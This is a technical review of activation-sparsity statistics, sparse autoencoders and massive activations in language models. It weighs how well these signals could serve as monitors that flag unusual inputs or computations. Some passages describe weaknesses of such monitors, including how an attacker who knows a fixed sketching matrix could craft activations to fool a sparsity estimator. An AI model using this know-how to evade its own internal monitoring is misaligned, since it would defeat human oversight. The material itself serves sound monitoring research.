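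Two existing systems use sketches, though neither measures sparsity. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a company serving a model is running the model it advertises. The company sends random projections of its activations, and a verifier repeats the computation and compares the projections. From two output tokens, this method detected a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. Fingerprints of this general kind take about 5 to 20 bytes per token, whereas an activation vector of 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes. Because the method tests whether two computations match, it would not flag an unusual computation that the company ran faithfully.

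*LOCKR* (2026) describes a detector trained to find wrong answers that a diffusion language model has settled on. Diffusion language models write by repeatedly revising a whole passage. The detector uses a matrix of random signs to reduce each activation vector to 128 numbers, partly so that its inputs are the same size for models of different widths.

LOCKR generates its matrix once and reuses it. Doing the same with Lopes's estimator would weaken its guarantee, which assumes that whoever chooses the vector doesn't know the matrix. Lopes proves that for any fixed matrix with fewer rows than columns, every vector has a counterpart with identical measurements and a large effective count. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 measurements, even a vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a counterpart with an effective count of at least 34. An attacker who knew the matrix and could control the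 activations very precisely could use this to mislead the estimator, so a monitor that relied on sketches should keep its matrix secret.

### Locating attention heads

Compressed sensing is most useful when each measurement takes a lot of computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which attention heads a model needs for a given task. Heads are the parallel units that make up each attention layer, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 of them. Here x lists how much switching off each head changes the model's accuracy, and most of its entries should be near zero. For each measurement, the researchers switched off a random set of heads and tested the model on 100 school mathematics problems.

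One hundred such measurements were enough to identify five heads whose removal lowered mathematics accuracy by 41 percentage points on average over three runs, and general performance by about one point. In a separate comparison, the method did as well with 100 evaluations as testing all 1,024 heads one at a time. It assumes that the effect of removing several heads together is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one.

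The sparse vector describes how much the model depends on each of its parts over a whole test set, and every measurement requires damaging the model, so this is not monitoring. The method could suggest which heads to watch, but its results on dangerous knowledge are discouraging. On a benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, Bair and colleagues found that performance was only weakly localised in Llama 3.1 8B, and no method they tried reduced it by much.

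### Coordinate sparsity and feature sparsity

The more serious difficulty for a sparsity alarm is that features can be sparse when coordinates are not, as in the three-colour example. Suppose that k features are active with strengths c₁ to c_k, and that their directions f₁ to f_k are random unit vectors:

h = c₁f₁ + … + c_k f_k

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. In a random one they share this total equally on average, so each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1/d. When d is large, its distribution is very close to Gaussian. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian values is Gaussian too, so each coordinate of h is approximately Gaussian with variance

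(c₁² + … + c_k²) / d

The number of active features affects only this variance, which doesn't change a scale-free statistic. The effective count of h is about 0.64d and its Hoyer sparsity is about 0.20, the same as for pure noise, whether one feature is active or a thousand.

Lopes's estimator calculates a vector's sparsity from estimates of its ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms. Let z be the list of all feature strengths, most of them zero. Each coordinate of h is the dot product of z with a row of approximately Gaussian numbers, so h is in effect a set of d Gaussian measurements of z. These give a good estimate of ‖z‖₂, but estimating ‖z‖₁ in the same way would require Cauchy measurements, which h does not provide. One therefore has to decompose h to find out how sparse z is.

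Real feature directions need not be random, and some coordinates do stand out in real models. Suppose instead that the coordinates of each direction have heavier tails than a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of κ instead of 3. If k independent features are active with equal strength, the kurtosis of h is about

3 + (κ − 3)/k

If the coordinates follow a Laplace distribution (κ = 6), the kurtosis is 6 with one active feature, 3.3 with ten and 3.03 with a hundred. Kurtosis varies randomly by about 0.08 between Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so a monitor could distinguish one active feature from ten but not fifty from a hundred.

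The sparsity of h can also change while the number of active features stays the same. For example, if a hundred features are active and one that lies along a single coordinate axis triples in strength, top-k energy rises. The greater concentration that Jin and colleagues measured on harder problems is therefore not evidence that the model used fewer features.

### Whether the features are recoverable

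If coordinate sparsity is uninformative, a monitor could try to recover the features and measure their sparsity instead. The SAEs described earlier, with 4,096 coordinates, 16,384 features and about 100 active, give a rough test of whether h contains enough information. Ignoring constants, recovery needs

k ln(N/k) = 100 × ln(16,384/100) ≈ 510

coordinates, an eighth of the number available. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses the same expression as its unit of recoverability and cautions that the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. Lopes's rule of doubling it gives about 1,020. Because the dependence on N is logarithmic, the result hardly depends on whether the SAE has the right number of features. With a million features and 100 active, the expression is still only about 920.

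There is ample room by this test, but the test assumes that the feature directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the directions have to be learned from the activations. Shi and colleagues add that a learned dictionary can reconstruct activations well without identifying the true directions.

Recovery also depends on how one reads out the features. The figure of 510 applies to methods that search for the best overall combination. An ordinary SAE computes each feature's strength in a single step, as a weighted sum of coordinates followed by a threshold, and the overlaps between features interfere with the result. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that when the directions are random and there is no noise, single-step readout works if

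d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in any feature's strength, on a scale where the strongest possible feature has strength 1, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. For 100 active features among 16,384, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 12,000 coordinates, three times as many as the model has.

This bound is sufficient but not necessary, and a Gaussian approximation like the one Vompa uses is less pessimistic. If all 100 active features have strength 1, the interference on any other feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, about 11 of the 16,284 inactive features would appear active on a typical input. A threshold of 0.6 reduces this to about one, but misses an active feature on roughly every second input. Single-step readout therefore nearly works for features of equal strength. A monitor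 might need to detect a weak feature, however, and one with a strength of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from the interference.

More elaborate readouts can recover some of what is lost. Vompa compared several on layer 18 of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B by replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Prediction error rose by 0.100 with a single-step SAE and by 0.041 with one that repeatedly finds and subtracts the strongest feature. Both reconstructions explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, so explained variance is a poor indicator of whether an SAE has captured what the model uses. Another method, which adjusts all the features together at each step, gave almost no improvement after four steps and did worse than the single-step SAE after eight.

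### Measuring feature sparsity across layers

Deng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how many features are active in language models. They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary of directions Φ and then searches for a few coefficients α that reconstruct each activation vector. Their preferred measure was the normalised loss, computed from averages over a dataset:

(‖h − Φα‖₂² + λ‖α‖₁) / (λ · max α)

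The weight λ sets how strongly the method favours small coefficients. If the reconstruction is perfect, this quantity equals the estimate described earlier, the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the quantity is larger.

Deng and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic vectors built from random directions, which make the coordinates of h look Gaussian. The normalised loss still separated these vectors from real Gaussian noise and from two other kinds of data that are not sparse mixtures. Decomposition can therefore detect sparsity that a ratio computed on h would miss, but it needs thousands of vectors to learn the dictionary. They warn that the measure may work less well when the features greatly outnumber the coordinates, because the data then become harder to distinguish from Gaussian noise even with this method.

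In real models, some of the features Deng and colleagues found had a clear meaning. The three strongest in GPT-2's vector for the token "season" corresponded to television and radio shows, seasons of the year, and lengths of time. The researchers then measured sparsity at every layer of four small BERT models, which are trained to fill in missing words, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Sparsity was highest in the initial token vectors, fell in the middle layers, and rose again towards the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect a growing number of higher-level features and that the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

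This pattern is tentative for two reasons. First, the measure levels off beyond about 20 active features, well below the 100 or so found with recent SAEs. Second, Deng and colleagues used the same λ for every layer of a model. A fixed λ has less influence on longer vectors, so unless the vectors were rescaled first, differences in length between layers could explain part of the pattern. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition from SAE activations instead, so its result depends on how well the SAE has recovered the features.

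## What sets the normal value: coordinates, layers and model size

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a sparsity ratio of 4 can be normal at the first token of a prompt but very unusual at the second. Normal values also differ between layers, and between models that behave similarly. Within a single model, normal values vary mainly because of massive activations.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

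*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first reporting, in 2021, that a few coordinates in GPT-2 take extremely large values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced such values through seven Llama and Qwen models and found them at only a few tokens, in a few coordinates, and in the intermediate layers. These coordinates become large together and keep almost fixed proportions to one another.

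Massive activations usually occur at the first token. When Sun and colleagues put each item of a model's vocabulary at the start of a text, more than 98 per cent produced massive activations there, in every model, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention changes its vector in the same fixed way in every prompt. In a trained model, this change turns the vector towards a particular direction. For input in that direction, an early MLP produces an output that grows as the square of the input, and adds it to a few coordinates. Later layers add little to those coordinates, so the large values remain until one or a few layers near the end add values of similar size and opposite sign. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in the same way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

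In Llama 2 7B, counting each layer as two blocks (attention and MLP), the fourth of 64 blocks creates the massive activations and the 62nd cancels them. In Llama 3 8B the last block cancels them, so moving a monitor back one layer from the end could change its normal values completely.

Tokens with massive activations tend to be attention sinks, which attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful to that head. Tokens with massive activations are convenient places for the spare weight because normalisation makes their vectors nearly identical. However, attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that adding a second normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. A variant that normalised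 only part of the input to attention cut it to 92. Attention sinks stayed almost as common in both, and the models predicted text about equally well.

Researchers are less sure why training produces massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they stabilise training. Gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, build up at a token that many later tokens attend to. Normalisation divides a token's gradient by the size of its vector, so a larger vector reduces the build-up. As evidence, the paper reports that a modification that eased this build-up suppressed massive activations but left the attention sinks in place. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the gradient depends on the size of the whole vector, to which the largest coordinate contributed only about 5 per cent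 in their small model. They also showed that weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights, limits how large the activations become. When Sun and colleagues switched weight decay off, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and predictions became slightly worse.

These accounts are compatible, and both imply that the size of a massive activation is largely a by-product of design and training settings. The largest coordinate can be forty times larger in one model than in another of equal ability, which is a problem for any statistic that depends on it.

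### One coordinate against 4,095

Take a vector of 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviation 1. Its absolute values add up to about 3,270 and its squares to about 4,096, so its effective count is about 2,600. Now set one coordinate to 1,000. The absolute values add up to about 4,270 and the squares to about 1,004,000, and the effective count becomes

4,270² / 1,004,000 ≈ 18

Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.21 to 0.95. Nothing has happened to the other 4,095 coordinates.

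The statistic still responds to those coordinates, but it responds just as readily to the large one. The effective count falls from 18 to 15 if the small values change from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which is a substantial change in their concentration. It falls from 18 to 14 if the large coordinate grows from 1,000 to 1,200 instead. A monitor therefore couldn't distinguish a reorganisation of the whole vector from a modest change in one coordinate. Hoyer sparsity is worse still in this range, because the change to a Laplace distribution moves it by less than 0.01, compared with 0.09 when there is no massive activation.

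### The effect on sparse autoencoders

Decomposing the vector into features does not avoid the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The large coordinates keep fixed proportions to one another, so they lie along a single direction. The activation vectors vary most along this direction (the first principal component), which accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of their variance.

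Delisle and Tan trained each SAE several times from different random starting weights and ranked its features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because many combinations of features can add up to the dominant direction, and limiting only the number of active features does not favour one combination over another. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the features' activations, the share of GPT-2's top 50 with a match rose from 6 to 95 per cent.

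The dominant direction also flatters the SAE's accuracy. If w is its share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correction is a factor of about 890. The model's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

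To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before passing the vector to the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the models with the problem, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B.

This matters for a detector that learns which features are normally active. At tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B (from a family of open research models) and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features for the dominant direction, so the pattern of active features there depends mostly on chance during training. Delisle and Tan did not test an anomaly detector, but trained classifiers seem to be little affected. When they fitted probes for four text-classification tasks to the 20 most informative features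 of each SAE, subtracting the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Taking massive activations out of the statistic

The simplest fix is to ignore the first token. Delisle and Tan did this on texts of up to 128 tokens and recomputed the dominant direction's share of the variance.

| Model | Share with all tokens | Share without the first token |
|---|---|---|
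| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

The remedy works for GPT-2, and for Llama as long as the text begins with the special start token. It fails for Pythia and Qwen, where later tokens evidently have massive activations too. An engineer who tested it only on Llama could easily miss these failures, and a change in prompt format could stop it from working on Llama as well.

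A monitor can instead drop every token whose vector is unusually long. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8 per cent of vectors that were longer than five times the median, which cut the dominant direction's share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The right cutoff depends on the layer. A cutoff of twenty times the median worked equally well at layer 7 but removed nothing at layer 30, where the share stayed at 75 per cent. The monitor also can't raise an alarm at the tokens it drops. This matters little if they are at the start of a prompt, but more if they are line breaks scattered through it.

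A third option keeps every token but leaves the known large coordinates out of the sum. In the worked example, this restores the effective count to about 2,600. Capping the large coordinate at ten times the median absolute value instead gives about 2,590. The statistic stays scale-free because the cap grows with the vector. The large coordinates have to be identified separately for each model. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed used for training, and no two versions shared any of their three largest coordinates. Within one trained model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

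Leaving a coordinate out is safe only if its variation has little to do with the input. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to attention raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.7 to 449. Replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9, so the model's predictions depend on the coordinate being present but hardly on its variation. Deletion did much less damage in the paper's recurrent models, which carry a running memory forward instead of using ordinary attention.

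Delisle and Tan's results suggest that this isn't true of every model. When they replaced the strength of the dominant direction with its average at the same token position, prediction error did not change in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, the direction evidently holds information beyond token position, and a statistic that leaves out the direction loses that information.

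### Layers and normalisation

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several models. A scale-free statistic removes this difference between layers, but it still changes as massive activations rise and fall. In the twelve-layer Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the initial token vectors, 21 per cent after the second layer, 93 per cent after the fourth and 64 per cent after the last. In untrained copies, the share stayed between about 4 and 5 per cent throughout, so the pattern results from training.

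After the final normalisation step the share was only 6 per cent. Normalisation removes the differences in length between vectors, which is why one direction stops dominating the variance across tokens. This helps a detector that compares many vectors, for example by estimating how their coordinates vary together. It does not change a ratio computed on each vector separately, because RMSNorm divides all the coordinates of a vector by the same number. In the worked example it turns the 1,000 into about 64 and shrinks typical values from 1 to about 0.06, but the effective count is still 18. The low share is therefore only a weak reason to measure the sparsity of a single vector after normalisation.

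The exception is that most models multiply each normalised coordinate by its own learned gain, which does change the ratio. McClendon and colleagues found that large coordinates tend to have small gains. If the gain on the coordinate with value 1,000 were a hundredth of the other gains, the effective count after normalisation would be about 2,560. Whether this happens depends on the model and the layer, and a few lines of code can check it.

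### The choice of axes

Rotating the space of activation vectors preserves every vector's length but changes its sparsity ratio. For example, a 45-degree rotation takes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the length at 1 but raises the ratio from 1 to 1.41. The vector from the worked example has an effective count of 18 on the original axes and about 2,600 after a typical random rotation. The count is about 4,080 after a Hadamard rotation, in which each new coordinate adds or subtracts all the old ones with equal weight. This rotation spreads the value of 1,000 across all 4,096 coordinates, contributing about 16 in magnitude to each.

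Engineers rotate activations in this way before quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits), because one huge coordinate would otherwise force such coarse rounding that most of the others became zero. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measured the effect with the crest factor, the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. In the inputs to the models' layers, it ranged from 7 to 47 before rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation. A Gaussian vector with 4,096 coordinates has a crest factor of about 3.8. Rotating one input of Qwen3-4B in separate blocks, a common shortcut, still gave a crest factor of 7. A monitor attached to the rotated vectors would need new thresholds, even though the rotation itself leaves the model's computation unchanged.

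A statistic that depends on the coordinate axes is hard to justify if those axes are arbitrary, and kurtosis can test whether they are. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes kurtosis across the mean-centered coordinates of the vector at each layer and token position. If features pointed in random directions, the result would be about 3, the Gaussian value. If kurtosis is far above 3 and the excess disappears when the vectors are randomly rotated, something in the model lines up with the axes. Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis this way when they found that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that gains also tie the stream to its axes, because a rotation can't simply be absorbed into the weights when each coordinate has a different gain.

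High kurtosis is weaker evidence for a monitor than it may seem, because a single coordinate can produce it. In the worked example, one coordinate raises kurtosis from 3 to about 4,060, although the other 4,095 have no special relation to the axes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) avoids this confusion by also reporting persistence, the fraction of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier, and start-token concentration, that coordinate's magnitude on the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens. Recomputing kurtosis without the massive coordinates would help show whether the axes matter to ordinary processing.

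### ReLU and gated neurons

Besides the residual stream h, a monitor could read the neurons inside an MLP. Unlike the residual stream, these have natural axes, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In older designs this function is ReLU, which outputs exact zeros for inactive neurons, so a monitor can count the active ones.

Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a smooth function such as SiLU, defined as x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For an input of −5, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives −0.03. Almost every neuron therefore has a small nonzero value, and the count of nonzeros is the same for every input. Changing the activation function can thus make this count uninformative even when just as few neurons matter for each input.

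*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how many small activations can be set to zero without much loss of accuracy. Its rule keeps the largest entries until they make up a fraction p of the sum of absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and p = 0.75, it keeps the 4 and two of the 1s, so five of the eight entries are zero. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model retains at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy.

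### Sparsity and model size

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity in thirteen pretrained models on nine benchmarks, mostly of commonsense reasoning and general knowledge. They tested several vectors, including the input to the MLP, which is the normalised residual stream, and the neurons' final values.

| Model | Layers | Coordinates | Critical sparsity, MLP input | Critical sparsity, neurons |
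|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 29% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 43% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 51% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 28% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 36% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 37% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 42% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 40% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 39% | 71% |
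| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 48% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 54% | 66% |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama but irregularly in Qwen, whose 3B model tolerates more zeros among its neurons than the 7B or the 32B. The 3B has more layers than the 7B but is narrower, and Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that such differences in proportions explain some of the irregularity. They found no clear relation to depth or width alone. Instruction tuning can also raise or lower critical sparsity. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B reached 84 per cent for its neurons, compared with 74 per cent for the pretrained version. In Qwen2.5 3B, instruction tuning lowered the figure from 71 to 60 per cent.

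Critical sparsity measures how well a model tolerates having activations set to zero. This tolerance can rise without any change in the activation vectors, so a higher critical sparsity in larger models does not show that their activations are more concentrated. For Gaussian noise, setting the smallest half of the entries to zero removes only 20 per cent of the sum of absolute values and 7 per cent of the energy. A model that can withstand that loss could have a critical sparsity of 50 per cent with no concentration at all. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models withstand more loss, since these models kept their accuracy at lower values of p.

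They also report that effective rank, as a fraction of the number of coordinates, falls as models grow. They use the matrix version, which is computed over all the tokens in a batch and can't exceed the number of tokens. Unless the batches held many more tokens than the widest model has coordinates, the fraction would fall somewhat even if all the models' activations were equally varied.

McClendon and colleagues found more direct evidence that massive activations grow with model size. In Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median increased with scale. An earlier definition counted a coordinate as massive only if it exceeded 100 and was at least 1,000 times the median. These thresholds miss the same pattern in small models, where all the values are lower.

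Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation because they replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, Szatkowski and colleagues found that the average critical sparsity of a layer's experts was similar to that of ordinary models and hardly changed between tasks, but some experts were far sparser than the rest. A statistic computed inside the experts could therefore change just because the model used different experts for a token. Averaging over many tokens would reduce this problem but would also hide a brief anomaly.

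### Carrying a threshold to another model

A scale-free statistic is unaffected by the magnitude of the vector, but it can still vary with model size. The raw sparsity ratio of a Gaussian vector is 27 at the width of Gemma 3 1B and 59 at the width of Gemma 3 27B, so an alarm set to go off below 30 would flag nearly every such vector at the smaller width and none at the larger. Hoyer sparsity corrects for width, with values of 0.208 and 0.205 at these widths, but it doesn't correct for massive activations, gains or the alignment of features with the axes.

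The best evidence that thresholds might transfer between models comes from Szatkowski and colleagues, who applied the same values of p to Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Outside some early layers, a given p produced similar shares of zeros in both families. That is close enough for deciding which computations to skip, where an error of a few percentage points does little harm, but a monitor needs more precision. Jin and colleagues found a rise in Hoyer sparsity of about 0.04 for contradictory contexts. If two models' normal values differed by that much, a threshold carried from one to the other would be off by the size of the whole effect. Szatkowski and colleagues also warn that massive activations could make thresholds unstable on unfamiliar data, and they attribute some stray values in Gemma 3 27B to these activations.

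A threshold should therefore be used only on the model and layer where it was measured. Even a new version of the same model needs a new measurement. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the gap between the few largest coordinates and the rest was still widening when training ended, long after the set of largest coordinates had stopped changing.

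## What moves the statistic: difficulty, familiarity, length and style

Even at one layer of one model, a sparsity statistic varies from input to input. Jin and colleagues have studied the causes most thoroughly, and found that harder inputs produce sparser last hidden states.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, described sparsity as a response to distribution shift, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The revised version, whose title still refers to shift, describes it as a response to difficulty and warns that the change in sparsity may not be obvious in individual samples. Difficulty and shift can occur separately. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is a familiar kind of task but a hard one, while a simple question about an invented animal is new but easy. A statistic used to detect unusual inputs needs to respond to the animal question and not to the multiplication.

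### Four ways to make a task harder

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They computed top-k energy, Hoyer sparsity and effective rank, along with the sum of absolute values, which is not scale-free. They made tasks harder in four ways.

The first was to use harder mathematics problems. On DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 problems with difficulty scores, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters had higher top-k energy on harder problems. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate where its last hidden states were sparser, with a correlation of −0.915 between accuracy and top-10% energy.

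The second was to add wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The MMLU-Pro benchmark has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. Jin and colleagues made versions with 15 and 20 options by altering existing wrong answers, for example by flipping a sign. In Qwen2.5-3B, sparsity rose with the number of options in nearly every subject, but it also differed between subjects.

The third was to put a false statement in the context, such as that an equation states that nine expressions are equal, instead of two. Sparsity also rose in the largest models tested.

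The fourth was to lengthen the context from 8,000 to as many as 64,000 tokens while keeping the question the same. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, longer contexts produced sparser vectors in the final layers. However, the added text changed the content of the context as well as its length. In one example, the question is about a pine forest, but the background contains a notice about ad blockers and a creationist account of the Ice Age.

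Longer contexts and extra options both lengthen the prompt, so these two experiments can't separate difficulty from length. Harder mathematics problems may also be longer, or come from different topics. The false statements give the cleanest comparison, because changing "two" to "9" leaves the length and topic almost the same.

### A stray word against a false statement

Jin and colleagues also compared four kinds of context in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In their example, the question asks what colour mangoes are on the inside.

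| Context | Example | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Bananas are white inside | 57.2% | 67.2% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 58.2% | 67.7% |
| Counterfactual | Bananas are green inside | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| Random | Promotion | 76.0% | 82.0% |

Jin and colleagues interpret the table as a gradient in which sparsity increases as the context moves further from ordinary language, but the steps are very uneven. Replacing a true statement about bananas with a false one raised top-5% energy by 2.6 percentage points, while replacing it with a single random word raised the energy by 18.8 points. A threshold low enough to catch the false statement would also flag many prompts that begin with a stray word, such as a heading pasted by accident.

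Length may explain part of the last row, because the random context is one word and the others are whole sentences. If so, sparsity does not consistently rise or fall with length, since the shortest context is the sparsest here, while the longest contexts were the sparsest in the long-context experiment.

The same comparison lists effective ranks, as fractions of d, of about 0.67 for the first three contexts and 0.60 for the last. These values can't come from the paper's formula, exp(entropy)/d, which gives at most 0.35 when 5 per cent of the coordinates hold 57.2 per cent of the energy. It reaches that maximum when the energy is spread evenly within that 5 per cent and evenly within the rest. The listed values may be the entropy divided by its maximum, ln d. The direction of the change still agrees with the other measures, but the values are not a suitable baseline for the formula.

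### Averages and single inputs

The correlation of −0.915 between sparsity and accuracy almost certainly comes from groups of problems, because a correlation this strong is unlikely when each answer is either right or wrong. Averaging removes most of the variation between the problems in a group, so the correlation doesn't show that sparsity almost determines whether a model will answer a given problem correctly.

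Suppose that difficulty and sparsity have a correlation of r across single problems, and that someone averages sparsity over the n problems at each difficulty level. If the relationship is linear, the correlation between difficulty and these averages is about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

With r = 0.2 and n = 100, this is 0.90. A relationship that accounts for 4 per cent of the variation between single problems can therefore look nearly perfect in a plot of averages.

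The DeepMath results include correlations for single problems, which are much weaker.

| Model and layer | Correlation of difficulty with top-5% energy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.129 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | 0.5% |

Statistical significance does not make such correlations more useful to a monitor. In a sample of 10,000 problems, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

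To see what the correlations mean for an alarm, compare a problem that is one standard deviation harder than average with one that is one standard deviation easier. If the values follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.271 puts their mean top-5% energies 0.56 standard deviations apart, and a correlation of 0.129 puts them 0.26 apart. The AUROC for telling two such problems apart is

AUROC = Φ(shift / √2)

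where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x, and the shift is in standard deviations. This gives 0.65 for the 1.5B model and 0.57 for the 3B.

A shift of half a standard deviation is representative of these experiments' findings. It gives an AUROC of 0.64 for single inputs, and a threshold that flags 5 per cent of normal inputs catches only about 13 per cent of shifted ones. Averaging over 100 independent inputs makes the standard deviation of the average ten times smaller than that of a single input, so the same shift becomes five standard deviations and the AUROC exceeds 0.999. The statistic could therefore be used to detect that an account's traffic had changed over a week without identifying which request was responsible.

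Averaging over the tokens of a single response helps less, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.46, instead of 0.1 for uncorrelated tokens, and the AUROC reaches only 0.78. Adding more tokens would barely raise it.

Jin and colleagues used sparsity for a task that tolerates errors of this size: choosing worked examples of suitable difficulty to include in a prompt. A poorly chosen example only makes the prompt slightly less helpful. They report better results on MATH-500 than with two standard prompting methods.

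### The last layer and the earlier ones

The trend is clear only near the end of the model. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, top-k energy fell slightly and effective rank rose as difficulty increased, the reverse of what happened at the last layer. In the long-context experiment, the middle layers hardly changed while the final ones diverged sharply. Jin and colleagues conclude that sparsity in the middle layers is not a reliable indicator of difficulty.

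They suggest that the effect appears late because the final layers consolidate the information needed for the answer. It could also come from massive activations, which some models cancel in the last few layers. If the cancellation were incomplete and varied with the input, top-k energy would change even if the other coordinates stayed the same. Recomputing the statistic without the largest coordinates would test this.

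The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token, so its sparsity may mostly reflect how certain the model is about its answer. In that case, a monitor could get similar information from the probabilities. Comparing inputs for which the model is equally certain would test whether sparsity adds anything.

The direction of the effect could also differ outside reasoning tasks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the trend for creative writing or multilingual text. They propose studying sparsity when models state falsehoods, but leave open whether it would be unusually low or high. An alarm that checks for only one of these could therefore miss falsehoods.

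### Training a small model from scratch

To find the source of the trend, Jin and colleagues trained models of up to 1.34 billion parameters on artificial facts. They generated a network of symbolic entities joined by relations and wrote each fact as a short string, such as one listing an entity, a relation and a second entity. Some facts followed from others by rules that chained several relations.

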